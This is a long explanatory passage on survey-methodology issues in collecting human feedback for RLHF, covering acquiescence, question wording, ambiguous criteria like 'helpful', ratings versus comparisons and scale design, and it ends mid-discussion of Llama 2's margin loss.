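Acquiescence is the tendency to agree or say yes whatever the question is about. In a 1967 study that Kamoen and colleagues review, people were generally more likely to agree with positive statements, such as that advertising leads to better products, than to disagree with the matching negative ones. If they had only been reporting their opinions, the two proportions should have been about the same. However, the experiments with "forbid" and the text ratings show the opposite tendency, to say no or disagree. Which tendency is stronger seems to depend on the words and the setting.

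Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, can affect feedback tasks that offer something to agree with. For instance, InstructGPT's annotators answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response gave harmful advice. Some labelling tasks also show a suggested answer and ask whether it is correct, which makes "yes" both the agreeable answer and the quickest one. Acquiescence can't affect a choice between two responses, because neither option is a "yes", although annotators may still favour one side of the screen.

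Because people differ in how readily they agree, acquiescence may make the label on a borderline response depend on who judged it. If it instead made every response equally likely to be called harmful by mistake, it would inflate the number of harmful labels without changing how the responses rank.

Eckman and colleagues mention acquiescence as a risk in labelling, but the hate speech experiment they cite was not designed to isolate it. Annotators who saw each question on its own screen may have applied more labels because they considered it more carefully, as Eckman and colleagues suggest, or partly because they agreed more often. A split-ballot test could help to settle this. If 40% of one group of annotators said yes to "Is this response harmful?" and 70% of a similar group said yes to "Is this response harmless?", at least 10% must have been ready to say yes to both.

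### A delivery van and three questions

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) followed the effect of wording through to a learned reward, although their participants judged paths on a map instead of text. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, while hitting a sheep lost them 50 and ended the trip. They also lost one point for each move on ordinary road and two for each move on brick. A coin added one point, and a roadblock subtracted one more. Participants then saw 50 pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and chose one path from each pair or answered "can't tell".

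The researchers wanted to know which of two theories better described the choices. Under "partial return", people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under "regret", they prefer the path whose moves are closer to the best possible ones. Suppose one van detours to collect a coin and ends up with −2 points, six moves from the destination, while another drives straight ahead and ends up with −3 points, two moves away. The first van is ahead by one point under partial return. The second is ahead by three under regret, because being four moves closer to the destination outweighs being one point behind. Each theory converts its own difference into a probability with the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

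Nine people answered each version of the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage choices based on partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage choices based on regret.

The question about immediate outcomes raised the share of choices that partial return predicted correctly from 54.8% to 65.2%, a statistically significant change. The question about decision-making made no clear difference, apparently because people were already judging the van's decisions. Regret correctly predicted 69.9% of choices with the neutral question and 68.7% with the reworded one.

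The researchers also tried stronger interventions. In one experiment, they taught participants to calculate partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, and asked them directly about that quantity. In another, they showed the calculated figures beside each path.

| What changed | Choices matching partial return | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
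| Training and the question | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Figures shown beside each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

The first number in each cell comes from the control group. The rows are only roughly comparable because the last experiment used different pairs of paths and a different neutral question. Still, rewording moved choices toward partial return by about 10 percentage points, and training by about 22.

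To see how this affected the learned reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to many subsets of the choices. They then worked out how a van would drive if it followed each function, and scored the driving with the true points. When the fitting assumed the matching theory, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. The researchers judged this from the curves, not a statistical test. Oddly, the question about decision-making also improved the learned reward without bringing people's choices measurably closer to regret. Some of that improvement may be chance.

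A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. With ten people per version, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it unintentionally made choices fit regret significantly better. Even people who study preferences can misjudge the effect of a wording, and the researchers had chosen the questions in the main experiment by ranking their own suggestions.

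The 10-point shift in the main experiment comes from several hundred choices, but each group had only nine people, so a few with unusual habits could account for part of it. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for failing comprehension or attention checks. The result therefore applies to people who understood the task, and is weak evidence about hurried annotators who did not.

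### From paths to chatbot responses

The van experiment resembles preference labelling in format: people compare two options, and a model learns from their choices. But the participants knew exactly how many points everything was worth, while annotators have no such scores for qualities like tact or clarity. The paths were also fragments of longer trips, so people could reasonably judge a path either by what it had earned or by where it was heading. Most chatbot comparisons involve a single complete response, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between their theories then largely disappear. The experiment is more similar to labelling when annotators judge one turn of a long conversation, where a clarifying question, for example, may be the best decision even though it achieves nothing immediately.

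Rewording the questions changed the answers surprisingly little, even though immediate outcomes and good decision-making are different things. Whichever question people got, their choices still depended on where each path left the van, so they seem to have partly answered the question they thought worth asking instead of the one they were given.

Researchers could directly test how wording affects feedback on chatbots by randomly splitting raters into two groups, showing both the same pairs of responses, and asking one group which response is "better" and the other which is "more helpful". None of these experiments did that. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey on wording, but they varied the prompts that people rated, not the question people were asked about them.

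### Two meanings of "helpful"

Even when the wording is fixed, annotators may understand it differently. Suppose a user writes that her father has died and she doesn't know how to arrange the funeral. One response is a checklist of whom to call, and the other offers condolences and asks whether anyone is with her. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses the checklist, and one who takes it to mean supportive chooses the condolences. Ghafouri and colleagues add a third possible meaning, actionable. Researchers in psychological measurement call this kind of disagreement about meaning a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

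Asking the same two annotators again can't reveal that they interpret the question differently. Each would repeat their own answer next week, and their test-retest agreement could be perfect, because repetition only checks whether each person applies a standard consistently. An even split between the two interpretations also affects the reward model in the same way as indifference.

Defining a term for raters may only move the ambiguity into the definition. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes instructions for AI raters that define helpfulness by context, so a helpful response might show empathy to someone in a difficult personal situation but be concise on a practical matter. A request for help arranging a funeral fits both descriptions. The instructions also call for the kind of help a friend or a subject expert would give, but a friend and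 a funeral director would probably answer that request differently.

Cognitive interviewing can expose such differences before the main data collection. A researcher gives a draft question to a few people and asks them to restate it in their own words or think aloud as they answer. If one person says "which reply tells her more" and another says "which reply is kinder", the researcher rewrites the question and tests it again. Eckman and colleagues recommend this kind of testing for labelling tasks, and note that survey organisations may spend weeks or months on it. It is better to ask people to restate the question before they choose, because people in Wu's swapped-choice experiment readily justified choices they had never made.

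Statistical methods can find differing interpretations in existing data. Differential item functioning analysis tests for questions that two groups answer differently even though their other answers suggest they should agree. For example, nurses and programmers might agree about which responses are accurate and which are warm, but nurses might call the warm ones "helpful" far more often. Factor analysis shows which ratings rise and fall together. Ratings of "helpful" might correlate with ratings of "informative" in one group and "kind" in another.

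These methods need information about the annotators and several ratings of related qualities, so they don't work on a dataset that contains only prompts, responses and winners. They also compare groups, so they will miss a difference that is equally common among nurses and programmers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend the methods but did not apply them to their own two datasets.

If annotators disagree because they have different values, Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a developer might train models that adapt to different users, but if they have only understood the word differently, the developer should fix the question. The two causes are hard to separate in practice. The annotator who prefers condolences may understand "helpful" correctly and believe that a grieving person needs comfort first. To find out, the developer could ask separately which response is more informative and which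 is more comforting. If annotators agree on both but still disagree about which response is better, they probably differ in values.

Outsiders can rarely check how companies handled any of this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. They concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is not enough to evaluate deployed systems from the standpoint of people with different values.

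### Do annotators read the guidelines?

Developers usually try to define a criterion in written guidelines, but survey research gives reason to doubt that this is enough. In studies that Eckman and colleagues review, respondents tended not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they thought they already understood the term. Few annotators would think to look up an ordinary word like "helpful". Survey researchers therefore put essential definitions in the question itself. InstructGPT's labelling screen instead put extra information about three of its questions behind links or in pop-up text.

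Survey researchers also recommend simple language. Eckman and colleagues advised keeping questions at or below an American eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), allows up to tenth grade. Developers can simplify their instructions, but not the legal or medical answers that annotators judge. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether simpler wording or on-screen definitions improve labels. The 2026 course describes both as principles tested in survey research, but that does not show that they work for preference labels.

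When a survey question lists only common items as examples of what to include, people tend to leave out less common ones. There is some direct evidence of a similar effect in labelling. Parmar and colleagues (2023) found an "instruction bias" in datasets for language understanding, where workers relied too heavily on the examples in their instructions. This can make a model look better than it is, because the test data repeat the same patterns as the training data.

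Something similar could happen with preference labels, although Parmar and colleagues did not study them. If every example of a good response in the guidelines is a bulleted list, annotators may start to favour bulleted lists, and the reward model will learn the same preference. A developer could test this by randomly splitting annotators into two groups and giving both groups the same rules but different examples.

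Practice with feedback may work better than written rules alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained some participants to use partial return and others to use regret. Both groups followed their rule in about three-quarters of their choices, but their average agreement with it, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Training can therefore get annotators to apply a standard they only partly agree with. This helps a developer who wants its own definition of "helpful" applied consistently, but the labels then no longer show what the annotators themselves prefer.

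## Should people rate responses or compare them?

Most developers ask annotators to compare responses rather than rate them. Experiments only partly support many researchers' belief that people find comparing easier and do it more consistently. The two methods also sometimes favor different responses.

### The case for comparisons

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn choices into measurements. He assumed that a person's impression of something varies from moment to moment. Impressions of response A might vary around an average of μ_A with a standard deviation of σ_A, and the person prefers A whenever their impression of A is stronger than their impression of B. If the impressions vary independently and follow bell curves, the probability of choosing A is:

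$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages are one point apart and both standard deviations are one point, people will choose A about 76% of the time. A researcher who sees A win 76% of comparisons can work backwards to estimate the gap between the averages without asking anyone for a number. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

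Comparing responses is useful because people use numbers differently. Suppose Ana rates response A at 7 and response B at 6, while Ben rates them at 4 and 3. Both think A is better by one point. But if Ana rates only B and Ben rates only A, B will seem two points better. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses.

Even experts differ a lot in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 after seeing reference paintings for the score levels. Their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the paintings, since the specialists worked in three groups that scored different ones.

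One person's use of a scale can also change over time. This has long worried designers of recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or products. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, summarise reasons that Kalloori and others have given for asking users to compare items instead: relative questions may be quicker and easier to answer, users' ratings drift, and earlier items act as anchors for later ones. For example, an annotator who has just read ten poor responses might give a mediocre one a 6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a rating generally depends on an unstated baseline, whereas the researcher can control the baseline in a comparison.

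### The case for ratings

A choice between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. An annotator who picks A over B may think both are excellent or both are dangerous. A simple choice also doesn't show how much better the annotator thinks A is.

Ratings are also easier to reuse. Fifty ratings are enough to rank 50 responses, though with many ties, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,225 judgements. Researchers can skip many of those pairs, but they still need several comparisons to place each response. A rating on a seven-point scale can also convey up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two options.

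Researchers can partly correct for people's different uses of a scale by standardising the ratings (subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation). Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on machine translation. They asked 16 students to rate 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others to compare the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between students was about the same for ratings (0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and comparisons (0.24). Standardising raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28.

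Students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves when pairs came up again, at 0.51 against 0.40 for ratings, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. They found their task only slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating. Comparing was hardest when the translations were similar or equally bad. Rating was difficult mainly because students had to weigh different kinds of error against each other.

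A later review, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), criticizes researchers for making blanket statements about the advantages of comparisons without measuring reliability. It cites agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons from the same experiment. However, the experimenters had first removed the least consistent students, leaving eight raters and five comparers, so these figures are weak evidence that ratings are more reliable.

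In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants who rated clips of simulated movement generally did not find the task difficult. But ratings from casual users can be very noisy. Kreutzer and colleagues recall an earlier, failed attempt to improve the translation of product titles using 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop. The researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

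### Preference reversals

Slovic's evidence for constructed preferences included cases in which people choose one option but put a higher value on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, demonstrated this with 261 male students, who chose between pairs of bets and later set a price for each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

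- The safer bet had a 97% chance of winning $4, and otherwise lost $1.
- The long shot had a 31% chance of winning $16, and otherwise lost $1.50.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that students who chose the safer bet in a pair often set a higher price on the long shot. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, at $3.85 and $3.93.

Carelessness does not explain these reversals well. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times. He had bid 400 points for the safe bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot. Each bet was worth about 385 points on average. He said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same researchers found similar reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

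They thought this happened because different questions lead people to focus on different attributes. When people set a price, they start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so that amount has the most influence. When they choose, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more.

Something similar could happen with the two explanations of why the sky is blue. An annotator who rates them separately might give B a 6 because everything in it is correct, and A a 5 because it leaves out the physics. Seeing them side by side, the same annotator might find B's three paragraphs much too long for a nine-year-old and choose A.

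The gambling experiments do not show that ratings and comparisons of text will conflict, because they used bets instead of text and compared choices with prices instead of ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein had found in 1968 that people's ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the probabilities, as their choices did.

### How often do the two methods disagree?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first study to test this on a chatbot-style language model. The researchers generated pairs of responses with Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, one at a time, and 13 others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with the option of calling a pair equal. The researchers then combined three workers' answers for each item and checked whether the ratings and comparisons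 agreed.

They disagreed for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but it swaps the human figure with the one for GPT-3.5, which did both tasks as well.) This sounds as if the two methods usually favour different responses, but most of the disagreements involve a tie:

| Ratings and comparisons of the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
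| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners for only about one pair of responses in seven. When both gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Many of the rating ties probably reflect differences too small for a seven-point scale to record, especially if the researchers rounded the average ratings to whole numbers, as they did in a separate check of agreement.

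People also disagree when they use the same method. In that check, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only the worker or only the majority called the pair equal. Agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63% when scored the same way. Both figures are modest, because workers answering at random in the same proportions would score roughly 55%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even the same people repeating a comparison after three days preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

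Much of the 59.4% could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. Some of it may come from the method, since two panels of three should agree more often than one person and a panel. Having another 13 people make the same comparisons could have separated the two causes. Zhao and colleagues cite the result as if the same annotators had used both methods, which would make it much stronger evidence of reversals than it is.

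Some workers' explanations resemble the ones for gambling. In one case, people comparing two responses favoured the one that contained more information and found the other dull. People rating them separately marked the more informative response down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which density helped in the ratings and accuracy mattered more in the comparison. What people focus on seems to vary from pair to pair, so developers can't easily correct for it.

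Ratings and comparisons agree much more closely when people do both at once. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw two responses together, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the helpfulness ratings correlated with the stated preference at 0.90. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, where the students rated and compared the same responses as separate tasks, the correlation was only 0.55.

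The 0.90 is partly a result of the procedure. Averaging the answers over several annotators removed some noise, and people who have just given A a 4 and B a 3 are likely to choose A to be consistent. The comparisons still added information, because when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Experts who used both methods

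In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues had the same five experts rate and compare the same paintings, 50 in each of three categories, including landscapes. The experts first rated every painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs per category, choosing a winner or a tie for each quality.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. This difference exaggerates the advantage of a single comparison, because each expert's ranking used about 24 comparisons per painting but only one rating. For a fairer test, the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, so that a painting rated 4 beat a painting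 rated 3. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the ratings. Practice could explain part of this smaller difference, since the experts always rated the paintings first and already knew them when they compared them.

Comparisons also took the experts far longer, about 108 hours in total against 7 hours for the ratings, so one expert's comparisons took about as long as all 15 experts' ratings. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, and those three experts together needed about a fifth of the time that one expert needed for comparisons. The two correlations are measured against different rankings, so they don't prove that ratings are more efficient, but a project with a fixed budget may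 do better to collect ratings from more people than comparisons from fewer.

The researchers ended up using both ratings and comparisons. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on fixed the positions of 2, 3 and 4 on the scale. Without these anchors, a score based on comparisons would have shown that one painting was better than another, but not whether either was good.

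Translation research also partly supports comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others, in which people agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked the errors in each one separately. Kreutzer and colleagues had found no such advantage over five-point ratings, so the benefit may depend on the kind of separate judgement people make.

### Which method trains a better reward model?

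Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on their students' ratings and another on the comparisons. Scores from the ratings model had a correlation of 0.22 with an automatic measure of translation errors, compared with 0.13 for the comparisons model. A translation system trained with the ratings model also improved slightly more, by 1.1 points against 0.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. However, 800 translations is very little training data, and the extra information in each rating probably matters more than usual when there is so little data.

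Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with about 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses and a much stronger model. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
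| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

In the weighted version, a response that annotators called "much better" counted three times as much in training as one they called "slightly better". This almost eliminated the gap between comparisons and ratings, so plain comparisons seem to do worse mostly because they discard the strength of the preference. A further adjustment to the combined model raised its accuracy to 94.1%. The differences are small. All of these models also learned from annotators who saw both responses together, so the results provide little evidence about ratings of responses shown one at a time.

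The choice of method also affects how a finished model appears to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Human workers then judged the chosen responses against those of OpenAI's DaVinci-003 on 553 new instructions. When the workers compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the workers rated responses separately and the higher rating won, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained model.

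Bansal and colleagues conclude that each training method does better when the evaluation uses the same method, but their evidence is convincing only for comparisons. The model trained on comparisons leads by nearly six points when evaluators compare responses. The model trained on ratings leads by only 0.7 points when evaluators rate them, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. That lead may also be small because ratings tend to produce more ties, and each tie counted as half a win. The pattern they report would make sense if, for example, comparisons draw attention to accuracy. A reward model trained on comparisons would then favour accurate responses, and evaluators making comparisons would notice the improvement more than evaluators giving ratings.

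### Ranking several responses at once

Ranking several responses, as InstructGPT's labelers did, saves labour, but circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, cannot show up in a ranking. This may not matter much for experts judging one quality at a time. In the painting study, fewer than 5% of the possible triples were circular for each specialist.

Ou and colleagues tested several ways of ranking, in a study they wrote in 2022 and published in October 2026. Their 360 participants helped a program to shorten news articles or adjust the colours of photographs. In each round, the program showed one or more versions, the participant judged them, and an algorithm used the answers to choose settings for the next round. Each participant used one of six interfaces:

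- a slider for rating one version
- a choice between two versions
- a separate slider for each of several versions
- a ranking of several versions without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with distance, in which participants placed versions on labelled levels and could leave gaps between them.

In the text task, choosing between two summaries took about as long as rating one, so it took less time per summary. Ranking took longer per round, but no longer per summary than choosing between two. If that also held for ranking four responses, annotators would need twice as long as for one pair and would produce six times as many comparisons, although those comparisons would not be independent.

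All six interfaces had an "I don't know" option. In the text task, participants used it more when they had to rank without ties than when they could mark ties. Some of them probably used it to say that two summaries were equally good, which is different from having no opinion.

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distance. Their statistics support their claim that it led to significantly better results than all the other interfaces in the photograph task, but not their claim that it did so in the text task. There, the algorithm's estimate of how much participants liked the results was significantly higher with the simple choice between two summaries than with ranking with distance, and the other two kinds of ranking did not differ significantly from ranking with distance. On the other measure for text, the ratings that participants gave directly, ranking with distance clearly beat the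 single slider but not the set of several sliders.

The interfaces also used different algorithms. The two slider interfaces used one, the choice between two used another, and the three rankings used an extended version of the second. The researchers checked in simulations that the algorithms performed comparably, but simulated users may not make the same mistakes as people. The three rankings are easier to compare with each other because they shared an algorithm, and among them recording distance had an advantage only for photographs. The program was also learning one person's taste over at most 20 rounds, whereas a reward model learns from many people at once. The study is therefore better evidence about speed and the use of "I don't know" than about which interface would train the best reward model.

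### Choosing a method

Comparisons are a good default for training a reward model to distinguish between similar responses to the same prompt, provided annotators also record how strong their preference is. Comparisons capture differences that ratings miss, and they avoid the problem of people using a rating scale differently. If there are several responses to each prompt, ranking them should give more information for the same amount of reading.

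Ratings are better for deciding whether a response is good enough, for instance when a developer wants to remove poor examples from a training set. Wang and colleagues recommend models trained on ratings for this, because the models' scores keep the meaning of the original scale, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. The scores from their best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, with no set point at which a response counts as acceptable. Ratings also suit large collections that a project doesn't have the resources to compare, as long as each person rates enough items for the researchers to standardise that person's scores.

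When annotators are already reading two responses, asking them to rate both and then choose one should add little work. This combination trained the best reward model in Wang and colleagues' test. For evaluating the finished model, collecting separate ratings as well as comparisons is safer. Comparisons are more likely to detect a small improvement, but separate ratings are closer to how users will judge the model, since they normally see one response at a time.

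## What scale should annotators use, and should ties be allowed?

Many interfaces for comparing two responses let annotators record how much better one is, and some let them declare a tie or say that they don't know. For graded comparisons, survey research favours about seven options with a verbal label on each, although the findings come from attitude questions and sometimes conflict. Allowing ties makes sense as long as the developer trains on them instead of discarding them.

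### How many points?

People have to round their answers on a short scale. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, describe a question with only three options ("favor", "neither favor nor oppose" and "oppose"). Someone mildly in favour must appear either neutral or firmly in favour, and may pick between the two at random. More options make this rarer, but Alwin and Krosnick expected extra options to stop helping much beyond seven points, because people probably find it hard to tell one point from the next.

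One study estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five American surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Questions with more response options tended to be more reliable, with some important exceptions. But the questions also covered different topics, and topic affected reliability too, so scale length may not explain the whole difference.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, kept the topic the same. They asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate the service at a shop or restaurant on eleven different scales. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. For seven of the scales, the table shows how closely the two sets of ratings correlated, and how closely the ratings of particular aspects, such as promptness, correlated with an overall rating:

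| Points on the scale | Test-retest correlation | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Reliability was highest on scales with seven to ten points, but the differences are small, and none in the last column is statistically significant. Participants answered the same five questions eleven times in one questionnaire. They may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

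Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, instead found that five-point scales measured opinions better than seven-point or eleven-point scales. They used more than 45,000 interviews from 23 European countries. People said how far they agreed with statements about subjects such as immigration, then answered the same questions about an hour later, often on a different scale. The researchers used the correlations between answers to separate the effects of people's opinions, their habits in using the scale, and random error. The share of variation that came from opinion, which they called the question's "quality", averaged 0.53 for five-point scales, 0.39 for seven-point scales and 0.38 for eleven-point scales.

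Random error was about the same at every scale length. The longer scales did worse because people differed more in how they used them, and each person kept the same habits from question to question. Such habits can create false correlations between answers. The researchers calculated that if two opinions really correlate at 0.4, answers on the seven-point scales would correlate at about 0.48, and two-thirds of that correlation would come from people's habits. Similarly, an annotator who likes high numbers might rate the same responses highly for both helpfulness and honesty, even if the two qualities are barely related.

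The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because agree-disagree questions require people to translate their opinion into a degree of agreement. Someone who thinks immigration is disastrous for the economy might disagree that it is "bad" because the word is too weak. More points on the scale give people more ways to make this translation. Questions that ask directly how good or bad something is avoid this problem. *An overview of the scales' characteristics* therefore recommends six to eleven options for direct questions but no more than five for agree-disagree questions.

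A graded comparison asks directly which response is better and by how much, so its scale has two sides. For two-sided scales, Malhotra and Krosnick found that seven points gave more accurate measurements than three, five or nine. A seven-point comparison would have three degrees of preference in each direction and a tie in the middle. Anthropic's eight-point scale and Meta's scale, which has four degrees of preference for whichever response wins, are close to this length, but neither includes a tie.

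### Labels, midpoints and sliders

When a scale has only numbers, people have to guess what each point means. Alwin and Krosnick found that questions with more verbal labels were more reliable, and *Should I Label All Scale Points or Just the End Points* reports a general consensus that labelling every point produces better data. But Revilla and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which fully labelled scales were less reliable, and a later meta-analysis that found only a small benefit.

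Labels also complicate their own result, because their five-point scales had a label on every point while the longer ones had labels only at the ends. Adjusting for this using the meta-analysis raised the expected quality of a seven-point scale only from 0.39 to 0.42, but they acknowledge that the labels could account for the entire difference between five and seven points.

A midpoint gives people without a preference an accurate answer. Across the studies in a review by Lietz, which a World Bank blog summarises, between 6% and 23% of respondents chose a middle option when one was added. Most of them would otherwise have chosen a weak "agree" or "disagree" rather than "don't know". If annotators behave similarly, a tie option will mainly replace "slightly better" labels and leave most clear preferences unchanged.

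Sliders avoid almost all rounding. A PRISM participant could score two responses 70 and 60, and both would become a 5 on a slider with seven equal steps. But the extra detail is useful only if people would give similar scores again, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same annotator's scores for similar items typically shifted by about 15 points. In Preston and Colman's experiment, the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. That experiment is only indirect evidence about sliders, because participants wrote down a number instead of moving a marker.

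### How much information does a rating carry?

Researchers in human-computer interaction have compared scales by how much they reveal about a person's preferences. In theory, a ten-point scale can convey up to 3.3 bits of information, but some of the variation in ratings is noise. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated how much of the information is useful from existing data in which people had rated the same items twice, by calculating how much knowing one rating reduces uncertainty about the other. If a person's preference is stable and is the only thing connecting the two ratings, each rating must contain at least this much information about the preference.

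A two-point scale carried at least 0.42 bits per rating, a six-point scale 0.83 and a ten-point scale 0.81. More options helped up to a point, after which the extra detail was mostly noise. These figures would be too high if people remembered their first rating when they rated again. The estimates also come from an earlier study that was not designed to compare scales in this way.

Longer scales take more time to use, so Kluver and colleagues also estimated the information gained per second. The ten-point scale still yielded more, at 0.19 bits per second against 0.11 for the two-point scale. These figures imply that a rating took about 4.3 seconds on the longer scale and 3.9 on the shorter one. This difference in time should matter even less in preference labelling, where annotators spend most of their time reading.

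For products that depend on voluntary ratings, a simple scale may still be better. *The Effect of Feedback Granularity* (2022) reports that making ratings coarser usually affected recommendations less than even a small fall in the number of ratings. A chatbot company might therefore learn more from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many users click than from a ten-point scale that most ignore. Paid annotators have to answer whatever the scale, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

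### One person's "slightly" is another's "much"

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, both think the short explanation of why the sky is blue is moderately better than the long one. Ana rates it "much better", a label she uses whenever she is sure which response is better. Ben reserves that label for cases where the other response is useless, so he chooses "slightly better". Their ratings differ only because they divide the scale at different places.

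Vague wording makes this more likely. Alwin and Krosnick compare asking people whether they smoke "constantly, frequently, sometimes, rarely or never" with asking how many cigarettes they smoked in the last 48 hours. Annotators can't count how much better one explanation is than another, but guidelines could define "much better" by something they can check, such as whether the other response would mislead the user.

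Even one person can use the words inconsistently. Alwin and Krosnick draw on an older theory that a person's attitude often covers a range of a scale instead of a single point. If both "slightly better" and "better" seem acceptable to Ben, he may choose between them at random. Researchers can correct for stable differences between Ana and Ben by comparing each person's labels only with that person's other labels, but this doesn't remove Ben's inconsistency.

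Both problems affect the reward model when training uses the strength labels. Meta's method for Llama 2 subtracts a margin, m, from the reward gap before calculating the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

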